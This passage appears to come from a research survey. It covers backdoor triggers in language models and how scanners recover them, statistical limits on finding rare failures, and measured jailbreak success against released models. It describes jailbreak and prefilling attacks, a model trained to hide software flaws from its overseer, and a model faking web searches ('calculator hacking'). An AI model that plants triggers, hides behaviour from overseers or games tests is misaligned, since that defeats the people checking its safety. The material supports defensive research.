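A trigger may also take a different route through the network than the one an attack finds. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, an open model with a harmless trigger planted during its first training. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity still identified the language as English well into the later layers, after the trigger had taken effect. An attack that pushed the activity towards French might therefore find the model's usual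 route to French and leave the trigger's route unchanged. Nobody has shown that this happens in latent adversarial training, but it would explain why a behaviour can survive training against the same output.

### Recovering the trigger

The behaviour is much easier to remove if the defender can find the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write by filling in masked words over several passes. After its method identified the trigger, further training on 512 ordinary prompts lowered the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%, and the quality of normal answers barely changed.

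Finding the trigger is harder. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) pointed out that earlier work had not shown that its search methods recovered the real trigger rather than other text with the same effect. Methods have since improved, at least for short triggers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested a method for finding triggers that make a model's answers longer. The new method recovered a three-token trigger in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and data, while a comparison method did so in 7 to 19. Both recovered a one-token trigger every time.

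*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for triggers without searching through every possible text. Models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they learned from, so the Microsoft team's scanner gets the model to reproduce parts of its training data and collects the strings that keep recurring. It then looks for strings that behave like triggers. A trigger makes the output more predictable and unlike the usual answer, and the rest of the prompt has little connection with the trigger inside the network. Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates to see whether any changes the output substantially.

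The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to produce a fixed hostile sentence and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models trained to write insecure code. One of these triggers looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Inexact triggers worked surprisingly often. In the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the planted behaviour about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers. Many planted triggers are therefore much easier to find than ones that must be matched exactly, like a password. However, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases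 related to a Llama-2 model's trigger, but none of them set off the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could also train the model to ignore near misses.

A more basic limitation is that their scanner looks for fixed strings that the model has memorised. It also detects only the kinds of misbehaviour that its final check measures, which in these experiments were a repeated fixed output and insecure code. A trigger could instead be a topic or situation that people can express in many ways, such as the model having been deployed.

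Qin, Hua and colleagues, in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, tried to recover triggers of this second kind. They assumed the defender knows the bad response but not what causes it. They looked for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the response, then used a tool that breaks activity down into recognisable concepts to work out what those changes represented. This succeeded on three simple models based on Llama 3.1 8B. One refused requests about fruit, another was triggered only by fruit combined with snow sports, and the third by astrology in prophetic language. One researcher planted the astrology trigger, and another identified it without being told what it was.

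The method failed in more realistic tests. The team trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas, then tried to recover the peanut connection from the model's warnings about bananas. The team found changes that produced the warnings but could not connect them with peanuts. It had similar trouble with ordinary facts that an unmodified Llama model had already learned. The earlier successes may have depended on the toy models' fixed responses, which also gave some hint of the trigger. The team has stopped this line of research, though it still considers the problem solvable.

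### Planted and natural conditions

A reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog dismisses the 2024 results as ordinary backdoor research with little relevance to goals that a model develops in training. Researchers chose the trigger, wrote examples that pair it with misbehaviour and trained the model until it complied. A trigger that arises by itself, such as a model's recognition that it is being tested, might work differently inside the network. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a model with a planted trigger to a system that deliberately behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later. It concedes that its results apply to such a system only as far as the analogy holds.

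The objection is a good reason not to use these experiments to estimate how often natural failures occur or how well they survive training. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, used a condition closer to the feared one. They trained a model to report software flaws that a weaker overseer could also find and to withhold those that the overseer would probably miss. Early versions began revealing the withheld flaws after fine-tuning on unrelated data. The team had to add training specifically to make the model resist such changes, and the resulting model also withstood pirate-style training. Behavior tied to a hidden condition evidently does not survive further training automatically, but a determined trainer can make it do so.

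However, the objection does not save the claim that training on known failures removes unknown ones, because a single surviving failure refutes that claim, whatever its origin. Several failures survived ordinary fine-tuning in the Llama replication, and others survived training on near misses in the keyword models. A defender of the method would have to explain why natural failures should be easier to remove than planted ones. One possible reason is that a mechanism that judges the meaning of a situation is active on many ordinary inputs, so ordinary training can alter it, while a check for an odd string is inactive on those inputs and stays unchanged. This is speculation, but it would fit how easily the first versions of Finke and colleagues' model lost the planted behavior.

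The evidence also suggests that natural conditions are harder to deal with than planted triggers. Latent attacks had a large advantage against pasted patches but almost none against natural features of photographs, and Qin and colleagues' method worked on toy triggers but not on more natural associations. When a condition arises without poisoned examples, a scanner also has none to extract. If the server agent had accidentally learned to ignore warnings from a certain kind of machine, its developer would have no planted trigger to put back after training, and so no direct way to check whether the failure was gone.

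## Statistical estimates of rare failures

A developer who cannot check for one particular hidden failure can still estimate how often a model fails overall. The simplest way is to run many tests and count the failures. If the model never fails in these tests, that limits how high its failure rate can plausibly be, but does not show that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs. One random test passes with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

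$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. At any higher failure rate, a clean run would be even less likely.

If the server agent stops at all 100,000 warnings in a test, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a billion warnings would produce about 30,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot show this. It takes about three billion tests without a failure to support a rate of one in a billion. If each test took ten minutes, 10,000 copies of the agent running day and night would need almost six years to finish them. Even at a rate of exactly one in a billion, there would be a 63% chance of at least one failure in a billion warnings. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a lower failure rate, which would take about 58 billion failure-free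 tests to support.

When the tests find failures, the bound rises to about $4.7/N$ after one, $6.3/N$ after two and $7.8/N$ after three. Redwood's injury classifiers, which missed two or three of 2,447 injurious passages, could therefore have had true miss rates of up to about 0.3%.

### What the bound assumes

The calculation assumes that the judge makes no errors. If the judge detects only a fraction $c$ of the failures, the bound becomes $3/(cN)$, so missing half of them doubles the bound. If the judge never detects some kind of failure, the tests put no limit on how often that kind occurs.

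The tests must also be independent. Suppose the developer writes 1,000 warnings and has a program reword each one 100 times. If the agent treats all the rewordings of a warning alike, the 100,000 tests count as only 1,000, and the bound is 3 in 1,000. In practice some rewordings will make a difference, so the right bound lies between 3 in 100,000 and 3 in 1,000.

Finally, the estimate holds only if the tests come from the same distribution as real use, and an attacker deliberately breaks this assumption. A jailbreak that ordinary users would write once in a billion messages adds almost nothing to the failure rate in a random test, but an attacker who knows it can send it every time, and the failure rate on those messages may be close to 100%.

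A change in how people use the system can have the same effect without any attacker. Suppose the server agent ignores every warning from one brand of monitoring software, which accounts for one test warning in 100,000. The agent would have a 37% chance of passing all of 100,000 tests. If the operator later installs that software on enough servers that it produces a tenth of the warnings, the agent will ignore one warning in ten.

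### Deployment simulation

Developers can make tests more realistic by taking them from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for four models in its GPT-5 series. The team took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next reply, and another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team used the share of bad replies as a forecast and compared it with real conversations after release.

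When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the tests 54%. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

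The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real software environment. Changes in what users wrote mattered less. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tests that use only real user messages can therefore still come from the wrong distribution.

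Agents make this harder because their tools act on things outside the conversation. A developer cannot let an untested agent work on live servers to see whether it deletes anything. For OpenAI's coding agents, the team had another model simulate the results of tool calls. This simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code, records of past tool calls and read-only network services. A separate model that compared a real continuation with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources. A rate of 50% would mean that the comparing model could not tell them apart, although it might overlook differences that affect how the agent behaves.

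Even a perfectly realistic simulation is limited by its sample size. With about 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues calculated that they could detect a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred in at least one in 35,000 replies. This rate is nearly seven times the rule-of-three figure, because they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only after it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is a retrospective test in which it picked out one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

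The distribution can also shift after a successful forecast. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than they changed from one model to the next, though updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's records, but they can replay public conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data.

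### Failure on one input and failure over all inputs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given input $x$ produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, written here as $p(x)$. The failure rate over all inputs is the average of these probabilities over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs in use:

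$$R=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,p(x)\,]$$

Very different models can have the same failure rate $R$. One model might fail on every input with probability 1 in 10,000. Another might always fail on one input in 10,000 and never on the rest. A test that samples one answer for each random input cannot distinguish them. Anyone can make the first model fail by repeating any request often enough, and 10,000 attempts produce at least one failure with probability 63%. With the second model, a user has to find one of the bad inputs, which then causes a failure on the first attempt, while repeating any other input never does.

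In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that, for many harmful requests, open models had a small but non-zero probability of giving a harmful answer. They gave 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five models trained to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token, but 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

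Errors by the judging model probably inflate these figures somewhat. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63% of requests after 10,000 answers to each, even if every answer were harmless. Its error rate on Olmo's answers was almost certainly lower than that, because it flagged only 17.9% of the requests, but it may have made more mistakes on other models' answers.

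### Forecasting the worst inputs

An input's elicitation probability, $p(x)$, is more informative than its pass-or-fail results. An input with a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer can pass a test by producing only safe ones, but measuring $p(x)$ directly reveals the risk. Jones and colleagues measure $p(x)$ on a small set of inputs to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

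Let $Q_p(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one input in $n$ reaches or exceeds. This is roughly the worst value to expect among $n$ inputs. The method converts each probability into a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

which rises as $p$ rises but spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of inputs scoring above $\psi$ is close to a straight line, $a\psi+b$, when $\psi$ is large. The slope $a$ is negative. At the score that one input in $n$ exceeds, this gives

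$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\,Q_\psi(n)+b\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

(The paper prints the last formula with the sign of $b$ reversed.) Converting the score back into a probability gives

$$-\log Q_p(n)=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

Because $a$ is negative, every tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies $-\log Q_p$ by the same fraction. Suppose the worst elicitation probability is about one in a million among 100 inputs and one in 10,000 among 1,000 inputs. In base 10, $-\log Q_p$ has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast is then 2.67 for 10,000 inputs and 1.78 for 100,000, or probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. In practice, the method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test set.

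To check such forecasts, the team generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used a small set of requests to forecast how bad the worst request in a large set would be. Forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, including forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 100, the share was 72%. A simpler method, which assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, had a larger average error and underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

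The main method's forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average across all settings, measured on a logarithmic scale. Since 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of thousands on average, if both figures cover the same forecasts. The team suggests that small test sets often do not reach far enough into the extreme tail for the straight line to hold, and ten points are few to fit a line to.

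Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key piece of information. In some cases, no request in the test set reached an elicitation probability of 50%, but one in the larger set did. The method predicted this 75% of the time, so a developer relying on it would have missed a quarter of these cases.

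The team also forecast how often different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points in the cases where a developer most needs the forecast, which are those where no instruction in the test set had pushed the probability above 50%.

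The method assumes that the larger set comes from the same distribution as the test set. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt. The method also assumes that the worst inputs are extreme members of the same population as the others. A planted trigger violates this assumption, because no line fitted to the ordinary inputs would predict its elicitation probability.

### Importance sampling

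Measuring a small elicitation probability $p(x)$ directly takes a lot of computing. If $p(x)$ is 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Angell and colleagues reduce this number by importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered model that fails often, then correct for how much more likely the alteration made each answer.

Let $\pi$ be the original model, $q$ the altered one, and $h(y)$ equal to 1 if the judge considers answer $y$ harmful and 0 otherwise. From $k$ answers drawn from the altered model, the estimate is

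$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

Suppose two of the original model's possible answers to a request are harmful, with a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. The tester draws ten answers from the altered model.

| Answer | Probability in the original model | Probability in the altered model | Weight (original ÷ altered) | Times drawn | Contribution |
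|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 4 | 0.0008 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Any harmless answer | 0.9999 | 0.4 | Not needed | 4 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.001, and dividing by ten gives 0.0001, the correct value. The example's draws match the altered model's probabilities exactly, but real draws would vary around them. Ten answers from the original model would almost certainly have contained no failure. A real model has far too many possible answers to list, but the tester needs only the probabilities of the answers drawn, which can be obtained from both models.

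Angell and colleagues made their altered models by partly removing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had described. To keep the answers close to what the original model might write, they could also mix the two models' predictions or switch back to the original model after the first part of an answer. They chose the settings automatically, using a tenth of the requests. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

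That comparison left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples produced no failure. Some of the published estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, are far too small to check by direct sampling, so nobody knows how accurate they are.

The method can also miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. Suppose the original model in the example gave a third harmful answer with probability 0.0003, but the altered model gave it only once in a million draws. The true failure probability would be 0.0004, but almost every estimate from a few hundred draws would come out near 0.0001. The formula would still be correct on average, because the third answer would get a weight of 300 whenever it appeared, but that does not help a developer who makes only one estimate.

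An accurate failure probability for one input may be a poor estimate for similar inputs. The team had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to write jailbreaks. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, rewording raised it from about one in a million to 19%. If one input in 1,000 had a failure probability of 50% and the rest had one in a million, that input would account for nearly all of the overall failure rate. A developer who tested a hundred inputs would probably miss it.

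Angell and colleagues used their estimates on 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the split was random, so most requests probably had rewordings in both parts, which makes this test easier than predicting entirely new requests. The method requires access to the model's parameters, and the experiments covered single answers from models that do not reason before answering. Rare failures would be harder to estimate in an agent's run with many tool calls.

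### Failures too rare to find

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) examines how to estimate the probability that a random input will make a model output a particular token. The model always outputs its most likely token, so the randomness comes only from the input. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they knew from running each small model about 4.3 billion times. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, so direct sampling would nearly always fail to produce the token.

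One group of methods used importance sampling, with searches that made inputs leading to the target token more common. The other group, called activation extrapolation, did not search for such inputs. The best method in this group ran the model on random inputs, split the internal activity just before the output into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate was the share of these combinations that would produce the target token. This calculation assumes that the two parts vary independently.

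Importance sampling was more accurate in these experiments, but it depends on finding inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, so a search would give an estimate of zero. Treating the hash as random gives a sensible estimate of one in $2^{256}$. Wu and Hilton hope that better extrapolation methods could similarly estimate the probability of failures that nobody can trigger.

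A developer could train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure. Wu and Hilton point out that if the estimate comes from importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training again. A good extrapolation method could let the developer train against failures without having a single example of one, which is also the aim of relaxed adversarial training. So far, the evidence covers only models with at most four layers, artificial inputs whose tokens are independent, and single-token outputs.

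*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) identified a further weakness in the comparison. Search-based methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and the earlier study had corrected such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. The best method also depended on how heavily underestimates counted relative to overestimates. A new method had the smaller error on two of the three models when the two counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older extrapolation method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Counting underestimates much more seems more appropriate for a safety interlock, since an estimate that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous system.

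Another way to reach rare failures is to approach them in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate how often random prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers. Suppose a tester tries 100 prompts, keeps the ten that produce the longest answers, and generates 100 new prompts by varying these while staying above the length that the ten had reached. After three such stages, 20 of the latest 100 prompts exceed the target length. The estimated probability is

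$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.2=0.0002$$

or one in 5,000, after about 400 trials. Direct sampling with 400 prompts would have only about an 8% chance of finding one case. The method needs no access to the inside of the model, and Eshra and colleagues applied it to ten open models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 trials.

The method works because answer length provides intermediate steps. A learned stop may provide none, since the server agent either sends the next delete command or does not. The developer could try using the probability of that command as a scale, but this would not help with a password-like trigger. The prompts in the study were also strings of tokens generated from another model's vocabulary, so Eshra and colleagues describe their probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of failure rates in real use.

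### Why fixing failures spoils the sample

Adversarial training also complicates even the simplest estimate. Suppose the server agent has 1,000 separate flaws, each triggered by one in a million warnings, with no overlap, so it fails on 1 in 1,000 warnings overall. A test with 100,000 random warnings will find about 100 failures from about 95 different flaws, because a few flaws appear more than once. If the developer fixes those flaws and reruns the same tests, the agent will pass them all, even though about 905 flaws remain.

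About 905 flaws remain, and the true failure rate is about 0.09%, thirty times the upper limit of 0.003% that the rule of three would now give. The limit is too low because the developer used these tests to choose which flaws to fix, so the tests no longer represent the inputs the agent will receive. In a new set of 100,000 warnings, the agent would fail on about 90.

The original results can still provide an estimate if the developer counts how often each flaw occurs before fixing any of them. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of flaws seen exactly once by the number of tests. Here about 90 flaws would appear once, which gives an estimated failure rate of 0.09% after the repairs. This works only if each repair removes the flaw that the developer found and changes nothing else. Retraining a neural network may fix many related flaws or introduce new ones, and then only fresh tests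 can show the new failure rate.

Fresh tests also lose their value if the developer keeps testing until one set shows no failures. At a failure rate of $3/N$, a set of $N$ tests has a 5% chance of showing no failures. If the developer retrains 20 times without any real improvement and uses a new set each time, the chance that at least one set shows no failures is 64%. The bound is valid for a test planned in advance and run on the final model, but not when the developer retrains and retests until a model passes.

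Failures that attackers find cannot replace a random sample. If a team finds 50 failures in a week, the number depends on its skill and effort as well as on the model. Importance sampling could correct for this if the team knew how much more likely each input was in its search than in ordinary use. An automated search can sometimes supply these probabilities, but people who invent attacks cannot. If the developer then trains the model on the failures an automated search finds, the remaining failures will tend to be ones that the search rarely reaches, so later estimates from the same search may fall much faster than the true failure rate.

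## Released models under test and in use

An outside researcher who tests a released model can usually only send it prompts and read the replies. A refusal may come from the trained model or from a separate filter, and the reply does not show which. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's documentation, explains that both products run on the same model but Fable adds classifiers on top. The success rate of attacks on Fable therefore measures the learned interlock and these filters together.

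### Three Claude models under automated attack

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports tests of three Anthropic models at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The tests used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including privacy, cybersecurity and child safety.

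All three models were tested with two kinds of attack, a tree search and a persuasion attack. In the tree search, another language model wrote several versions of a request, read the target's replies, kept the most promising versions and rewrote them, for up to three steps. In the persuasion attack, the attacking model reworded the request once, for example by appealing to authority, and got no feedback. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judging models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

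| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
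| Both attacks, if one judge of five is enough | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Both attacks, if all five judges must agree | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also faced fixed disguises, such as codes and standard role-play templates. These succeeded in 0.17% of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Anthropic could fairly claim to have nearly stopped some well-known attacks on these two models. Attacks that adjust to the model's replies worked far more often.

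The models also had different weaknesses. Requests for help with developing software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%. Fable 5 had the lowest overall rate but was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. An average over ten categories is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do in the one category an operator cares about.

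Franco argues that much of Fable 5's advantage against the tree search came from how often it gave no reply. Among attempts that got a reply, the search succeeded at nearly the same rate on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. But each model replied to a different set of prompts, and those that Fable 5 answered may have been milder or harder to judge. An operator who wants dangerous requests blocked would also count no reply as a successful block. The comparison is more useful for explaining why the rates differ than for deciding which model is safer.

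Most of the tree search's successes on the two Fable models came at the first step. Franco concludes that further steps help an attacker little, but the search stopped after three steps, so the study cannot show what a much longer search would achieve. The adaptive attacks on research defences had much larger budgets and usually succeeded.

In a reading of some of Fable 5.1's replies to the persuasion attack, about a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied what the request had asked for. An automatic judge that read only the first sentence would have counted many of these replies as refusals. Qi and colleagues had found that older models rarely gave a harmful answer after beginning with a refusal.

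### A known jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report that the model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but that three simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

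One of these attacks was a jailbreak published on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on every request without changes and took the attacker about 15 minutes. Another attack, in which the attacker wrote the beginning of the model's response, succeeded 99.6% of the time. Qi and colleagues had described this weakness two years earlier.

A perfect score on direct requests was therefore almost no help in predicting how the model would respond to an attack. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also failed the easiest check a developer can make, rerunning the known failures. Struppek and colleagues do not know whether DeepSeek had updated its safeguards at all, so the result does not show that adversarial training had failed. They point out that a developer cannot patch copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

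### The cost of a reusable jailbreak

FAR.AI later compared four models by the cost of breaking them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a toolkit that combines parts of known jailbreaks into a very large number of attacks. The team ran several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and similar threats. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find one.

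Breaking xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 across all the domains and $24 for cyber requests alone. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The team found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

As with the attacks measured on Go programs, there may be an easier method that the testers did not try. FAR.AI held some attacks back and assumed a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The test also covered whole products, including their filters and monitors, so the good results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may be due as much to those layers as to training.

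### Why the rates do not compare

The success rates in these studies are not directly comparable. Struppek and colleagues report 98% to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using three attacks that they had selected or developed for that model. Franco reports 5.76% for Opus 4.8, using two general methods on every request, whether or not they suited it. The DeepSeek figure is close to the best an attacker has achieved, while the Opus figure is an average. DeepSeek's model may well be the weaker one, but the seventeenfold difference between the figures does not measure how much easier it is to break.

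The studies also defined success differently. Franco found 426 successful attacks on Fable 5 with these two methods, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. Both results can be correct because Franco counted a success whenever a prompt written for one request got a harmful reply, whereas FAR.AI required the same jailbreak to work on most requests in a domain. FAR.AI also tested only severe threats, and cybersecurity was one of the areas where Fable 5 did best in the Italian study.

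The choice of judges matters just as much. The success rate for Opus 4.8 is 1.37% if all five judges must agree and 10.39% if one is enough. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0% of the candidate successes harmful, while GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% harmful. The number of votes required also changes the order of the models, with Opus 4.8 doing slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes are enough.

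Scores on public benchmarks can differ even more. The cloud company Ubicloud ran several published safety tests and gave Opus 4.8 a score of 100 for resisting jailbreaks. It gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 93.5, although FAR.AI broke that model almost every time. Their results differed even on plain harmful requests, where Ubicloud scored DeepSeek's model at 84.42 and FAR.AI saw it refuse everything. The two organisations used different requests and judges.

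A comparison of models is sound when one team runs the same attacks on the same requests with the same judges, as FAR.AI did for the four models it tested. Even then, the ranking holds only for those attacks.

### Robustness that falls between versions

A new model is not always more resistant to attack than its predecessor, even though developers often present it as an improvement. In Franco's tests, the attack success rate tripled from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, and for persuasion alone it rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. Over the same update, the tree search's success rate on requests that endanger children fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. Anthropic may have worked on that weakness specifically, but any such work did not protect the model elsewhere.

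Part of the increase may be due to the attacker, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 in a later round with a newer attacking model. Franco argues that this does not explain the whole difference, partly because a stronger attacker should do better by about the same factor with every method, whereas the increase was far larger for persuasion. But a stronger attacker could help persuasion more than search, because the persuasion attack gets only one try and so depends heavily on the quality of the writing, while a search can recover from a poor first attempt. Franco also claims that the gap in tree search disappears when only attempts that got a reply are counted, but the paper's table gives 9.7% and 12.1%.

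Still, the old and new attackers were similar in size and came from the same model family, and better writing seems unlikely to explain all of an eighteenfold increase. Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, but by an unknown amount. Franco has not run the newer attacker on Fable 5, which would settle the question.

OpenAI also reported "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in the system card (the safety document published with a model) for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi. The company adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, but according to thezvi, this only partly solved the problem. OpenAI's tests caught the change, but an operator relying on results from the previous version would have missed it.

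Retraining can have such effects because it changes parameters that many behaviours share. A developer who trains a model to stop refusing harmless questions may also make it more willing to accept a plausible excuse for a harmful one. Franco raises this possibility for tests that reward refusal, but nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it explains Fable 5.1. Whatever the cause, evidence about a learned interlock applies only to the version tested. If the developer of the server agent updates the model to write better code, earlier tests provide little evidence that the new version will stop at warnings.

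Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and the early information about it is hard to interpret. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. When it does block one, an earlier Opus model answers instead. The drop may mean that the safeguards raise fewer false alarms, that they miss more dangerous requests, or that users are asking for different things. Telling these apart would require measuring false alarms and misses separately on the same set of requests.

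### Warnings in tests and in real use

All these attack tests rely on a model behaving in a test as it would anywhere else. OpenAI examined whether this holds for a behaviour very close to the server agent's: how agents respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how often six models responded correctly in a safety test and in similar situations from real use.

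The news site Infobae reports that all six models did worse in a test called "Respecting warnings" than in real cases taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Researchers had mostly feared the opposite, that a model would behave well while it was being watched and worse afterwards.

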